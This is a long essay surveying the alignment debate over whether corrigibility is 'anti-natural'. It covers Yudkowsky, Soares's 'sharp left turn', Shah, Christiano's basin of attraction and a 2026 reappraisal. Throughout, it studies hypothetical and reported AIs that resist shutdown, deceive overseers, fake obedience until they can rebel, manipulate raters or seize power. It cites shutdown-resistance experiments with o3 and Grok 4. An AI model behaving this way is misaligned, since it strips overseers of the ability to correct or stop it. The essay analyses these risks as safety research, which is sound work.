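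So the comparison suits an AI whose corrigibility is a patch on top of its goal, but not one whose goal includes corrigibility. Ordinary training seems likely to produce the patch. Developers reward an AI for finishing thousands of tasks and only occasionally for letting someone interrupt one, so it may well learn finishing tasks as its goal. MIRI's attempts at the 2015 shutdown button also show that it is hard even to write down a goal that would make an AI corrigible.

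*Simplifying Corrigibility* narrows the problem further. It argues that almost everything people want from a corrigible AI is compatible with effective planning, and that an AI that wants roughly what we want and doesn't resist modification would try to give itself the other properties. On this view, only the willingness to be modified is anti-natural, and it won't arise without an explicit solution or at least a convincing account of how training would produce it. If this is right, most of corrigibility is like a new topic for the AI to learn, but training it to accept modification, which matters most when something has gone wrong, is like teaching it a false sum.

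### The sharp left turn

In *A central AI alignment problem*, also from June 2022, Soares added an explanation of when the break would happen. He expects that at some point an AI will start to work very well in fields far from its training, such as physics, bioengineering and psychology, and will become able to threaten the whole world. He calls this the "sharp left turn". The AI needn't rewrite its own code for this to happen, just as humans left chimpanzees far behind without understanding or controlling their own brains.

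His example is a fictional company, OpenMind, that trains AIs in many games and simulations and finds it easy to give them goals in plain English. It teaches them to let certain characters remove them from a game, not to strip-mine the landscape in Minecraft, and to answer moral questions correctly. The staff conclude that MIRI's worries were unfounded.

Then one of the AIs takes the turn. OpenMind had also trained it not to convince itself that bad situations are unlikely, and that training still works, because accurate beliefs are useful for nearly everything. But its training to accept shutdown stops working, and the AI starts wanting to avoid shutdown and to deceive people when that helps.

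Soares pictures effective thinking as a well that many kinds of training push an AI towards. What the AI is trying to achieve is a "free parameter" of the well, and no similar well pulls it towards what people want. Effective thinking therefore doesn't rule out a corrigible goal, which fits the idea that corrigibility could be a new topic. But nothing holds the goal in place. Soares thinks that as the AI slides into the well, it will also acquire reasons to get around its trained restrictions. By default, without technical solutions to the core problems, he expects the restrictions to be "steamrolled", as arithmetic steamrolls earlier mistakes in adding.

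In the comments, someone compared effective thinking to the Grand Canyon and human values to a teacup, which is hard to hit and easily broken on the way down. The same comment compared corrigibility to a swimming pool on top of a mountain, which is easier to hit than the teacup, but if you miss it you slide all the way down. The comparison helps separate the claim that human values are a small target from the claim that a nearly corrigible AI tends to become less corrigible.

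Soares himself raised the objection that his theory can't be proved wrong, because nothing OpenMind finds before the sharp turn would reassure him. He named in advance some results that he wouldn't count against it, such as good scores on moral questions. He said that a better theoretical understanding of intelligence might change his mind, and so might AIs that passed certain levels of ability without a sharp turn. But he expected to recognise those levels only when he saw them, so it is hard to say whether any particular advance since 2022 should count. He also admitted that people who doubted him would probably go on doubting until it was too late, and called this inconvenient.

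The main evidence for the turn is human evolution. Once humans could reason about passing on their genes, they invented condoms instead of making that their aim. One reader called this a bizarre example, since humans are among the most successful species by that measure, and having unwanted children often doesn't help anyone's genes. That is a fair point about the result so far, but Soares was talking about what people want, and few want to maximise their genetic fitness. Another reader argued that evolution built only the reward system in our brains and that each person's values develop from it. On that view, we should compare people's values with what their brains reward, and the gap looks smaller.

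The same reader thought that corrigibility generalises "really badly", ordinary values tolerably well, and ways of weighing values against each other very well. So the reader accepts the prediction about corrigibility but would rather rely on values.

Another commenter granted that scientific thinking and the coherent pursuit of goals, including avoiding shutdown, both have a simple logical structure, but asked why an AI would learn them at about the same time. The commenter compared them to matter and energy, which are the same thing at a deep level, even though learning to produce a lot of energy doesn't let you produce much matter. Even without losses, making a kilogram would take the whole output of a one-gigawatt power station for nearly three years. Similarly, an AI might become superhuman at science long before it pursued goals coherently enough to resist its makers.

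It also matters how sudden the turn is. One reader suggested that if abilities improve gradually, developers can keep retraining the AI to correct each failure as it appears. But the reader thought that at some point people can no longer tell whether the AI's work is good, and that a less careful developer may increase the power all at once. A later review, *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, also presents the opposite claim, that alignment generalises further than capabilities. It attributes part of the disagreement to how much each side imagines the AI acting on its own rather than under supervision, and its conclusion is mostly pessimistic.

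### No proof of safety, no proof of doom

Shah had made his main objections the previous November. Going through the MIRI argument piece by piece, he usually agreed that people would need to solve each problem to guarantee safety, but not that we would almost certainly die without a solution. An uncharitable version of his worry, he said, was that Yudkowsky and Soares had a "Murphy bias", meaning they assumed the worst would happen unless someone had an ironclad argument that it wouldn't.

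Suppose there are five such problems, nobody solves any of them, and each might turn out to be harmless anyway, independently of the others. If each has an 80% chance of being harmless, our chance of survival is about one in three. If each has a 20% chance, it is about one in 3,000. So someone who thinks each problem is probably harmless can agree that all five are unsolved and still reject most of the pessimism.

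Shah had tried to construct strong arguments for doom and kept finding answers to them. Human values are complicated, but a superintelligence will certainly know about them, and pointing it at them might not take much more information. Relying on trained behaviour to generalise may amount to praying, but "it may in fact actually generalize". And many people will be trying to prevent a disaster. He claimed only that most of the cases they discussed weren't overwhelmingly likely to be unsafe, not that any particular scheme was safe.

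Shah also disputed Soares's claim that our values aren't latent in what an AI learns. He said that a lot of human values are latent in predicting text from the internet, and that training on human feedback isn't far removed from those values. This is a good reply for an AI that learns from text, because it has to model what people want in order to predict what they write. But the reply shows only that the AI will understand our values, not that it will act on them.

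Shah thought the second step might happen too. An AGI would already have our concepts from its earlier training, and he asked whether it would be so shocking if further training connected its aims to the right ones. He wouldn't have predicted this of GPT-3, which didn't understand the relevant concepts. But he said the real reason for his optimism was that he didn't believe an AGI must be coherent in a way that would keep corrigibility from working.

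### Rockets

Yudkowsky answered the charge of bias by comparing Shah's side to people planning a project. He recalled experiments in which people's expected case was indistinguishable from their best case, and reality was usually worse than their worst case. He also said that every rocket is close to exploding, because the strains and temperatures are large compared with what the materials can bear. Optimists about AI, in his view, think something special has to go wrong for that to happen. He added that engineers have to constrain every part of the design, and the first four launches blow up anyway.

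Yudkowsky argued that when you work with powerful forces, most surprises are bad. Being wrong about a rocket doesn't usually mean that the steel was stronger than you thought and the rocket came back with fewer scratches. A good forecaster would therefore be pessimistic enough that pleasant surprises were as common as unpleasant ones. He thought people were instead following a script in which cheerful beginners learn from failure and become grizzled veterans, but he said that with AI, the failure kills everyone before they can learn from it.

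Soares suggested that the optimists would say it wasn't obvious that they were in this kind of story, since many things work out easily and go unnoticed because people focus on the things that don't. Shah offered to bet on whether alignment researchers would become more pessimistic as their ideas failed. He withdrew the offer when he realised that the failure Yudkowsky had in mind was a superintelligence killing everyone, because nobody would be alive to settle the bet.

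The record of failed projects is a good reason to expect the first attempt at a corrigible AI to go wrong somehow. It is less clear that the record supports Yudkowsky's specific prediction that the AI will work extremely well and only its corrigibility will fail, since most ambitious projects fail by not working. The best argument connecting the record to his prediction is that developers can see when an AI isn't capable and will keep working until it is, but they may not see that it has stopped being corrigible.

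Shah then suggested a crux of his own. He said it was clearly true that if you build a superintelligence you can't control and haven't aligned, you die. But he thought Yudkowsky might also believe that people can't learn much about that situation from weaker AIs they can control, and Shah mostly disagreed with that. He could think of three reasons to believe it: those AIs might lack the core of general intelligence, they might be behaving well only until they could rebel, or progress might be so fast that nobody had time to study them.

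Yudkowsky replied that people do learn something from early failures. The researchers who met at Dartmouth College in the 1950s to make major progress on AI in one summer learned from their failure that the problem was harder than they had hoped, but not how to build AGI the following year.

### Which wrong goal?

When Shah and Yudkowsky met again on 13 November, Shah asked for a concrete story in which skill generalises and corrigibility fails. Yudkowsky said that an AI like a scaled-up MuZero would stomp on a Goomba, a small enemy in Super Mario Bros., because it is in the way of the AI's goal, and would remove humans for the same reason. So he thought the question was what patches the AI would learn against stomping on Goombas, and how those would fail to cover humans.

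Shah agreed for an AI that had a misaligned goal, but he wanted to know which goal it would be and how this training would produce it. Yudkowsky thought the goal would be very hard to guess, because someone who knew only that evolution selects for genetic fitness could hardly have predicted what humans would be like. He hoped that Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, might provide a real example by training a system to recognise non-violent text from GPT-3, then changing the texts enough to see what it had learned. Shah accepted that we aren't safe just because we lack a good story of how training would produce such a goal.

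Yudkowsky sketched one way this could happen, using an AI trained to predict text. At first it might have 66 separate desires that together produce good predictions, much as hunger and lust helped our ancestors pass on their genes. As it grew more capable, these might merge into a single goal other than good prediction. It would then predict well for as long as it expected people to check. If acceptance of shutdown was one of the original desires, the merged goal might not include it.

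A reader of Soares's post later described a similar process in a neural network that begins as a jumble of rules of thumb. Training favours the parts that pursue goals most effectively, and these gradually take over, but it doesn't favour parts whose goals match what the jumble as a whole was doing. The reader admitted they hadn't worked on the problem. Both accounts explain how a well-behaved AI could change its goal without anyone noticing, but not why it would lose its corrigibility, unless corrigibility also makes an AI less effective.

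They also discussed whether people could supervise a clever AI with help from another one. Shah proposed a debate in which two copies of an AI answer a question and argue, and a human judge rewards the better answer. The questions would start with mathematics and facts and end with what to do next in a pivotal act. Yudkowsky asked what the humans would do if each AI told them that the other's plan was murderous. But mostly he didn't believe that AIs trained this way on text would learn to design nanomachines before some other kind of AI ended the world. So they never argued about whether such an AI would stay corrigible.

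Yudkowsky was unhappy that the log ended there, with Shah's question about misaligned goals unanswered, and later wrote a reply. He repeated the argument from evolution and added that even if an AI did learn exactly what people reward, it would also learn their errors. For example, raters may give "200 of 600 people survive" a higher score than "400 of 600 people die", although the two describe the same event.

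The AI couldn't discover its mistake by experiment, because its behavior would be correct by the standard people gave it. If it tried manipulating a rater and the rating went up, the result would confirm that manipulation was part of its goal. An AI that learned to accept shutdown because doing so earned high ratings would have no reason to keep accepting it once it could control the ratings some other way. Yudkowsky wanted AIs to learn what the ratings were meant to measure, but said he had never found a reliable way to make them do so.

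These arguments apply to an AI that learns something unrelated to the ratings or learns the ratings exactly, but they apply less to one that learns what the raters meant. If raters make errors in 2% of cases, such an AI would agree with them in the other 98%, and only the 2% would push it towards learning the errors. Whether it learned them would depend on how hard the developers trained it and how many errors they corrected. One commenter on Soares's post proposed instead that only the user's behaviour from before the AI existed should determine its goal. The AI can't manipulate people in the past, although it may still misread what they did.

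In *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith responds to the version of this argument in Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book. He accepts that AIs may fail in situations unlike their training, but denies that a safe AI needs long-term goals that would still be good if it pursued them to the extreme. If he is right, developers have much less to get right in training. But the AI would still have to let people stop it the first time it could get away with refusing, and developers can't safely test this beforehand.

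## How did other researchers answer the list?

Christiano replied to "AGI Ruin" later in June 2022 with *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He listed 19 points of agreement with Yudkowsky and 27 of disagreement, and gave little argument for most of the disagreements. He doesn't argue directly against item 23, where Yudkowsky calls corrigibility anti-natural, and he mentions corrigibility in only two of the 46 points. But many of the others bear on whether an AI that accepts correction while weak would still accept it once strong.

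### What Christiano accepted

Christiano thought there was a good chance that powerful AIs would deliberately and permanently take power from humanity, possibly in an abrupt coup. He agreed that training an AI to maximise a reward doesn't generally make it want the reward. He added that past some level of ability, AIs with very different motives would all do well in training, because doing well is how an AI keeps its influence over the world.

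He also thought that an AI would learn to predict the results of its actions more robustly than it would learn a habit like "trying to help humans". If people trained it on examples of what somebody trying to be nice would do, he thought it would be more likely to eventually learn to imitate whatever produced the examples, mistakes included, than to learn a general habit of niceness. This is close to Yudkowsky's claim in item 21 that capabilities generalise further than alignment.

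Christiano objected to Yudkowsky's confidence. He thought Yudkowsky's points about unfamiliar situations were often roughly right, but too loosely argued to support several further steps of inference. He said much the same about the reasoning on consequentialism, and called the resulting claims "wildly overconfident". Ngo had made a similar complaint in 2021 and had spent several sessions trying to find the step that failed, whereas Christiano didn't name one.

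In one of his two remarks about corrigibility, he said MIRI's failure to find a formula for it wasn't much evidence that it is unworkable, because society has spent very little effort on alignment and MIRI would probably fail at most of the problems that established fields solve routinely. This weakens any argument from the number of failed attempts, but it doesn't affect the explanation for them, which is that the agents in the published designs score shutdown and their task on the same scale.

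### Before the first critical try

In item 3, Yudkowsky argued that people have to get alignment right on the "first critical try", when somebody first runs an AI at a dangerous level of intelligence. Christiano agreed, but he thought Yudkowsky often slid from this to a different claim, that people can't learn anything about alignment from experiments and failures beforehand. He pointed out that researchers already had toy models of alignment failures, standards for understanding neural networks they couldn't yet meet, and theoretical questions they couldn't yet answer.

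Shah had separated the same two claims the previous November, and Yudkowsky had answered that early failures teach people something without giving them the solution. The dispute was therefore about how much experiments would help, since nobody in the debate thought they were useless.

Christiano worried more about whether anyone would use the lessons. He thought companies could probably build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so nothing would force them to solve it until it was too late. In his view, this made the problem vastly harder for institutions but not much harder scientifically.

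In item 13, Yudkowsky warned that a clever enough AI might change its behaviour to look aligned, which would hide other problems from its makers. Christiano replied that researchers can study this kind of deception in advance. He said that everyone dies if they fail to solve it, but that solving it would let them study whatever it was hiding. This only partly answers the problem for corrigibility, because researchers can train a weak AI to fake obedience and see whether they catch it, but they would still have to guess whether the same methods would catch a stronger one.

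Christiano most directly challenged items 21 to 24 over the leap from safe tasks to dangerous ones. He thought no foreseeable way of building AI would require a big leap, because developers can keep training an AI as it gradually becomes more intelligent. He expected early powerful AIs to learn small tasks with quick feedback and then combine those skills in large projects, at first alongside many people. He thought nobody was likely to build the kind of AI Yudkowsky described, which practises on safe tasks millions of times and then builds nanotechnology.

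Small steps alone don't make an AI safe. If corrigibility has a 99% chance of surviving each upgrade, the chance that it survives 100 upgrades is only about 37%. But if developers notice and repair 95% of failures before the next upgrade, the chance of getting through all 100 without an unrepaired failure is about 95%. Christiano's argument therefore depends on people being able to recognise a failure, and an AI that has stopped being corrigible may have a reason to hide it.

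### Humans bred to be corrigible

In his other remark about corrigibility, Christiano responded to the argument that evolution failed to make humans care about genetic fitness. He considered natural selection a relatively weak analogy for training an AI, because people can deliberately shape the training, and he thought animal breeding was a better one.

He imagined people breeding humans for corrigibility and friendliness. He thought these humans would quite likely be corrigible and friendly across the current range of human behaviour. If the smartest of the friendly humans carefully kept the programme going, he thought it would plausibly break down only at a level very far beyond current human abilities.

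This is a good reply to anyone who treats the human case as proof that training can't instil a chosen goal, since evolution never tried to make humans want anything in particular. But breeders select humans by their behaviour, and humans who understood the breeding programme could behave well whatever their motives. Christiano had accepted that AIs with many different motives would behave well in training. He also admitted that the method would break down somewhere, so he differed from Yudkowsky mainly on how far it would work.

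In the introduction to "AGI Ruin", Yudkowsky wrote that he wasn't asking for provable alignment or an AI with exactly human values. He thought that with existing techniques, people weren't on course to get even an AI that reliably avoids killing everyone.

### Could AI do the alignment research first?

Christiano thought AIs would become useful for alignment before they became catastrophically dangerous. They would first help in small ways by generating ideas, finding problems with them and suggesting changes. By the time AIs could double the pace of AI research, he expected them to speed up alignment research greatly too. He also doubted that a powerful AI could hide its abilities until then, because training constantly selects for AIs that do impressive things. Before an AI could design nanomachines, people would have seen one do something slightly less impressive.

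Yudkowsky had rejected a similar suggestion in his emails with Shah in November 2021 because he thought alignment research was lethally powerful work however an AI did it. Shah suggested a milder wording, that any AI helping enough to make a real difference would almost certainly be dangerous already. Shah thought this was a major crux and wished the debate between Ngo and Yudkowsky had focused on it. Ngo pointed out that humans are general intelligences and can't destroy the world, so he wanted to know how much systems less general or less agentic than the lethal ones could do.

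Yudkowsky also argued, in his logged conversation with Shah, that optimists stayed optimistic by never saying exactly what the helpful AI does. He thought they pictured it supplying full recipes for nanotechnology when asked how powerful it is, but giving a mathematician a hint when asked how safe it is. This is a fair challenge to a vague proposal. Christiano's list of ideas, criticisms and changes is more specific, though it doesn't include a result that would make a powerful AI corrigible.

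The outcome also depends on which research speeds up more. Suppose that at today's pace alignment needs ten more years of work and dangerous AI is six years away. If AI doubles the pace of both, alignment needs five years and danger is three years away, so alignment still comes too late. If AI makes alignment research four times as fast and other AI research only twice as fast, alignment takes two and a half years and is finished half a year before dangerous AI arrives. Christiano accepted that help from AI doesn't make the problem go away. He used the argument against the idea that self-improvement would quickly make AI capable enough to be lethal before any of this help arrived.

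Yudkowsky also expected AIs that could do world-changing research to be very good at manipulating people. Manipulation is one of the two ways the shutdown-button agents fail. Christiano thought AIs might surpass humans at research and at persuasion around the same time, in either order. If anything, he expected research to come first, because developers would mainly train AIs for research and build tools to help them do it, and many AIs would work on it together. He later retracted one claim in this part of his reply, that AIs would make human work on alignment obsolete well before they needed a superhuman understanding of the world.

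### Soares and the plans

A month after "AGI Ruin", Soares surveyed other people's research in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022), which also serves as an answer to Christiano's gradual picture. He wrote imaginary conversations with researchers and warned that he had probably misunderstood some of their proposals. He asked how each plan would keep an AI aligned through the sharp left turn, when its abilities suddenly start to work far outside its training.

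One imaginary researcher, based on Vivek Hebbar, says that an AI learns a little from every step of training about how to achieve things and what people value, so developers with a perfect measure of what people value could keep training until the AI was both capable and good. Soares answered that this assumes all of the AI's abilities come from training. Much of what modern humans can do comes from their culture and textbooks, not their genes, and an AI could pick up abilities in a similar way without picking up any alignment. This comparison applies better to an AI that keeps learning after its developers stop checking how each lesson affects its goals than to a language model, which takes in much of human culture during training.

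Soares had a similar worry about eliciting latent knowledge, a project at Christiano's ARC. The project aims to train a second system that reports what the first one knows, so that developers find out as soon as the first considers deceiving them. Soares imagined scanning the brains of mammals throughout their evolution. You work out what the visual cortex is doing, and you can still follow brain activity well in the primates. Then one species invents language and abstract mathematics, and you can't use your tools to understand what it is thinking.

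Soares saw a more basic difficulty with training an AI to be truthful. He thought nobody knew how to build an AI that would reliably keep making as much diamond as possible after the turn, even though diamond is only carbon atoms in a certain arrangement. Truthfulness is more complicated because it depends on what the operators believe and on what counts as misleading them. People would also still have to make the truthful AI corrigible.

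In the exchange most relevant to corrigibility, someone whose name Soares had forgotten suggested that an AI can have a low impact and defer to its operators without a detailed grasp of ethics, so these may be easy targets to hit. Soares agreed that this is the basic idea behind corrigibility, and that a corrigible AI is plausibly a lot easier to get than one that wants everything humanity would want on reflection. But he said that having an easier target still leaves the problem of how to aim an AI at it and keep it aimed there through the sharp left turn.

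He therefore didn't need to call corrigibility anti-natural to make this argument, which applies just as well to aiming an AI at diamonds. The argument does depend on the sharp left turn, because if an AI's abilities grow gradually and mostly through training, developers can keep adjusting its aim.

### Eight people at DeepMind

*DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (August 2022) collects eight team members' anonymous views on every item in Yudkowsky's list. They gave their own opinions, which didn't represent DeepMind or its other safety researchers. Only some of the eight commented on any given item, so the ratings below aren't a full count.

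| Item | Overall response | Ratings from those who commented | Their reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21: capabilities generalise further than alignment | Among the most controversial | 1 agree, 1 mostly agree | Humans can overcome the problem of generalising alignment, so perhaps an AGI can too |
| 22: alignment has no simple core | Among the most controversial | 1 mostly agree, 1 unclear | "Help this agent" seems fairly simple, and some systems might tend towards alignment |
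| 23: corrigibility is anti-natural | Among the most agreed with | 1 agree, 2 mostly agree | AIs needn't be purely or arbitrarily consequentialist |
| 24: people confuse two approaches that both fail | Among the most disputed | 1 unclear, 2 mostly disagree | Few researchers confuse them, and neither is unsolvable |

The agreement on item 23 supports Yudkowsky less than it seems to, because the eight were rating a one-sentence summary, that corrigibility is anti-natural to consequentialist reasoning. Some looked only at such summaries when they answered, though all had read the original list at some point. One of the three who commented called the item misleading and preferred something Christiano had written about corrigibility. Another accepted the sentence but rejected what they took to be Yudkowsky's further view, that everything tends towards pure consequentialism.

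The team noticed more generally that people often agreed with an argument as Yudkowsky had stated it but disagreed about how much danger it implied, and thought it should have collected separate scores for the two. In its summary of item 24, the team said that it was working on corrigible AIs and expected that people might be able to overcome the difficulties, especially by avoiding arbitrarily consequentialist systems. So someone can agree with item 23 and still regard corrigibility as the best available plan.

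One of the seven cruxes they listed was whether consequentialism is a "powerful attractor" that AIs will tend to slide into as they improve. Soares thinks it is. One of the eight mostly disagreed with item 12, on the shift from lower to higher intelligence, because it relied on a sharp left turn, which didn't seem very likely to them. Another asked why people would count on alignment carrying over to dangerous situations when they could train for what they want in those situations. Yudkowsky had answered in 2021 that the first lethal mistake would kill the people doing the training.

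They suggested several ways of keeping AIs from becoming too consequentialist. One is process-based feedback, in which people judge the AI's reasoning instead of its results, so that it gains nothing from a result it reached by unacceptable means. They also suggested restricting what the AI knows about its own situation or limiting the range of work it does. About a year later, the survey's author wrote that the best language models seemed surprisingly non-consequentialist for how capable they were, and that they seemed to be becoming useful for alignment a bit sooner than they were becoming deceptive, though this could change. The author hadn't repeated the survey, but guessed that the team's opinions had stayed about the same or shifted somewhat towards disagreement with Yudkowsky.

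### "Don't steal" or "don't get caught"

The way children learn from punishment is one reason to hope that trained corrigibility will last. In a chat that followed up the 2021 conversations, Alexander and Yudkowsky discussed a child whose parents punish it for stealing. The child could learn not to steal, or only not to get caught. Alexander observed that most children end up with at least some real aversion to stealing, and asked why an AI wouldn't. An AI that accepts correction only when somebody is watching has learned the equivalent of "don't get caught", though the two didn't discuss corrigibility by name.

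Yudkowsky replied that children respond this way because evolution prepared them to. Some animals grow thicker fur in the cold, but the cold doesn't contain instructions for making fur, and another species won't grow any just because you put it in the cold. An animal needs more built-in machinery to grow fur in response to cold than to grow it regardless. In the same way, he argued, a parent's punishment triggers the growth of something largely in the child already.

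Alexander suggested a simpler explanation. A five-year-old is bad at stealing and gets caught even when it expects not to be. Its brain tries both "never steal" and "steal only when you won't get caught", finds that "never steal" works better, and never reconsiders. Yudkowsky thought that experimental psychology had ruled this out for stealing, because people reason much better about cheating than about the same logical problem with letters and numbers. But he agreed that a child could learn never to press a red button in this way, and never find out that pressing it is fine as long as you also press a blue one.

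So a weak AI might also develop a real aversion to resisting its makers, simply because it is bad at resisting. But developers would go on training it. Suppose getting away with a stolen cookie earns 1 point and being caught loses 5. A child caught half the time loses 2 points per attempt on average, but a thief caught only 5% of the time gains 0.7. As an AI got better at avoiding detection, training with the same punishments would begin to reinforce stealing, unless the aversion was strong enough to keep it from ever trying.

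Alexander then asked whether engineers could copy whatever makes humans learn real morals. Yudkowsky estimated that the genetic instructions for wiring the brain come to about 7.5 megabytes, assuming that a tenth of the roughly 750-megabyte human genome does anything and a tenth of that part wires the brain. He argued that these instructions evolved slowly through small changes, and that empathy developed partly from a way of predicting other people by imagining being them. Training a vastly larger network by gradient descent is a different process, and he didn't expect it to produce the same instincts.

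Alexander agreed that he had been confused, and dropped the subject to rethink it. He had overlooked that humans learn in two stages, first through evolution and then in childhood, by different methods, whereas a trained AI does both at once by the same method. This difference answers the argument from children, but it doesn't show that an AI would learn only to avoid getting caught.

Later in the chat, Yudkowsky said ordinary training might be enough for an AI of no more than human-level intelligence if developers trained it in exactly the conditions where they would use it, nothing it did there could kill anyone, and the score captured everything they wanted. A game like Minecraft might qualify. He said the whole difficulty of alignment is that no known task that would save the world from other AIs meets these conditions. Christiano's small tasks with quick feedback can be seen as an attempt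 to bring the work closer to meeting them.

### The replies after four years

In April 2026, a LessWrong writer called lc, who isn't an alignment researcher, compared "AGI Ruin" and Christiano's reply with what had happened since. *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* gives Christiano the better record. Christiano had predicted that AIs would learn small tasks with quick feedback and use them in larger projects alongside people, and lc thought this described the AIs of 2026 very well. No sharp jump in ability had happened by then. On item 12, lc argued that alignment methods only have to work from one model to the next, so the methods that aligned GPT-3 don't have to work on GPT-5.4.

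lc was torn on item 23. AI agents could by then understand the arguments against corrigibility, yet they followed new instructions without resisting when somebody changed them halfway through a task. The only contrary published evidence lc could recall was the 2024 experiment with Claude 3 Opus. That leaves out the later shutdown experiments with o3 and Grok 4, although a clearer instruction removed much of the resistance in those. Following new instructions is also a limited test, because an AI trying to please its current user would do so anyway. A harder test would be whether an AI lets people change its goals.

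Several commenters thought it was too early to judge. One expected AIs to become more coherent as they got smarter, and less corrigible as a result. Another compared the danger to a quantity that starts at −50 and rises by one each month, but does no harm until it passes zero. Developers would see more than four years of harmless models and conclude that their methods worked. The methods would then stop working in a month when the quantity rose no faster than before.

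They also disagreed about whether AI was helping with alignment first. lc pointed out that companies can train models to spot cheating by other models and review records of their behaviour. One commenter answered that models were much better at writing software than at the conceptual research that alignment needs, and that companies had more reason to train them for software. Another thought automated safety research had already produced stronger published results than automated capabilities research. Somebody replied that those results weren't central examples of the work needed to align a superintelligence.

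Christiano may have come to expect a faster takeoff. A commenter who had spoken to him a few days earlier reported that he now gave only a 40% chance to a slow takeoff, in which the economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. A faster takeoff would give developers less time between models to find out whether the last one was still corrigible, but it wouldn't refute his 2022 reply, which already allowed that AI might transform the world within months of having a large impact.

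## Is there a simple core of corrigibility that training could find?

Christiano's reply to "AGI Ruin" barely mentioned corrigibility, but he had given his view of it in a June 2017 post called *Corrigibility*. He argued that an AI that roughly wants people to correct it will help them remove its remaining faults. If he is right, training only has to make an AI approximately corrigible.

### A ravine and a balance beam

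Christiano used "corrigible" in the broadest sense, for an AI that helps him find out whether he built the right AI, fix it if he didn't, stay informed and in control, and make sure that his later AIs do the same. He had in mind an "act-based agent", which chooses each action by what its overseer wants in the short term. Overseers want an off button that works, so the agent turns off when the overseer presses it, for much the same reason that it fetches coffee when asked. The agent in MIRI's paper needs compensation for being switched off, but this one doesn't, and it doesn't treat the press as a clue to some hidden goal.

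Christiano thought an AI would need only a rough model of people to predict that they don't want it to lie to them. Yudkowsky had suggested that this seems easy only to humans. Christiano replied that judging whether a plan misleads someone is objectively easier than inventing a plan that does, and that smarter AIs will misjudge this less often. This is a good argument that an AI can predict what people want, but a trained AI might not care about those predictions, as an act-based agent does by definition.

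The more original part of the post is about how errors change as agents build successors. An ordinary agent passes on its own goal, mistakes included. If the goal starts out 10% wrong and each new generation accidentally adds one percentage point of error, it is 20% wrong after ten generations. A corrigible agent knows that its overseer would like the errors removed, even if it can't identify them. If the agent and the overseer remove half of the remaining error in each generation, and accidents still add one point, the error falls from 10% to 6%, then to 4%, and settles near 2%.

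Christiano compared the ordinary case to walking along a balance beam and the corrigible one to walking along the bottom of a ravine. He called the set of starting points that lead to the same good outcome a "broad basin of attraction". He said that an AI that accepts correction only because it shares its overseer's long-term values has no such basin, because a slight difference in values makes the two adversaries.

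He admitted that some small changes to a mind would knock it out of the ravine. A reader of his work illustrated this with a space probe that engineers can reprogram by radio. They can even change the programming language it accepts, so they can recover from many poor choices. But if they upload instructions that don't run, the probe won't respond to any later signal. Likewise, the halving in my example continues only while the AI accepts correction.

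Someone else told a story in which an AI resolves to help S, the person it serves, almost always, but not if S someday tries to hurt B. The AI doesn't expect the exception ever to matter, but it is no longer corrigible. The storyteller conceded that the story was made up and about a humanlike AI, but thought the argument for the basin seemed to rest on a story of the same kind. That complaint is fair, since Christiano called his own account "not at all formal" and it doesn't show that corrections would outpace new errors.

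### Fifty-one is prime

In 2018 Yudkowsky commented on an FAQ about Christiano's research. Christiano planned to train a weak AI to act in ways people approve of, have many copies of it work together as a stronger overseer, use that overseer to train a stronger AI, and repeat. The plan would work only if the AIs remained corrigible through every round.

Yudkowsky agreed that corrigibility probably has a core simpler than the whole of human values, but he doubted that training on examples labelled by humans would find it. To explain why, he described a superintelligence that believes 51 is prime, although 51 is 3 × 17. He thought there was a relatively simple description of a mind that holds this belief, suffers losses because of it, never learns better and is otherwise brilliant. But anyone who tried to train such a mind would be "swimming uphill hard", because so much of what makes it intelligent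 would push it towards the truth.

The example anticipates the false sums in "AGI Ruin". It also distinguishes between "non-natural" and "anti-natural", which are often confused in the later logs. An AI can't discover which goal to have by studying the world, so its makers have to supply one. Yudkowsky called a particular choice of goal non-natural for this reason, but he thought a mind could hold a simple goal without difficulty. He called deference anti-natural because almost any detailed way of thinking leads away from it.

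As evidence, he pointed out that humans didn't end up deferring to natural selection. He could imagine someone with an IQ of 100 deferring to aliens who eat babies, but found it harder to imagine once that person had an IQ of 1,000, had discovered decision theory, understood the aliens exactly and was rewriting their own mind. A later reader objected that he had conflated two claims. Adults with settled values wouldn't want to defer to a bizarre alien, but that doesn't show whether someone the aliens had trained from childhood would. The reader is right, and the position of developers is more like that of aliens training a child.

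Yudkowsky also expected trained networks to have "squiggles", rare inputs that look ordinary but make the network do something its trainers never intended. A powerful AI searches for unusual actions, so it would keep running into these squiggles. He thought the first AI in the chain would already have to be dangerously clever, since a person with an IQ of 100 couldn't build an aligned person with an IQ of 140 even in a thousand years.

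Christiano answered that he would train the AI on the strange inputs as they came up. He wanted only a model that never fails in a way people can't recover from, which leaves a lot of room for lesser mistakes. He thought there was more than a one-in-three chance that alignment scales up without much new work, and he thought Yudkowsky was more than 90% sure that it doesn't.

Christiano also thought he and Yudkowsky were asking different questions. Christiano wanted to know how much bigger a network must be to behave corrigibly on every input as well as do its job. Yudkowsky seemed to be asking whether an AI trained to be corrigible in one situation would still be corrigible in a new one. Christiano said he didn't care about that, though he later called this "much too strong" and explained that his plan didn't rely on corrigibility carrying over to new situations. But items 21 to 24 of "AGI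 Ruin" are about whether it does. The basin argument answers them only if developers can keep training the AI in the situations where it is dangerous.

One commenter suspected that the broad basin consists of AIs that seem corrigible until they are able to rebel. Christiano replied that an AI waiting to rebel isn't in the basin. A broad basin is one that an AI can leave only through some definite break, not through tiny losses of quality. It doesn't follow that developers can prevent the break. This definition makes the claim easier to believe, but it also means that the basin protects against gradual drift and not against deception.

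### Can every thought be corrigible?

Christiano hoped that overseers could check an AI's reasoning one step at a time. Yudkowsky objected that much of intelligence doesn't happen in words. He argued that someone who can talk about the board game Go but can't learn from playing it isn't fully intelligent, so the overseer would have to inspect steps like "learn an intuition for Go by playing Go". He thought that if people could see that such a step would combine with others to form an intelligent and corrigible mind, they would know enough to build that mind directly.

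The list of questions included an example of how harmless steps can go wrong together, even when none of the AIs involved means any harm. One group of AIs, asked to increase YouTube's revenue, proposes getting more views. Another group takes on the job of getting more views without knowing what the views are for, and counts every view three times.

Soares argued in September 2021 that a plan can resist interference even when humans keep re-evaluating it. The same could be true of an AI built from small approved thoughts. That is a reason to test the thoughts' combined effect, but not to expect the test to fail, because the people approving the thoughts may be choosing the target.

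### Why simplicity might decide it

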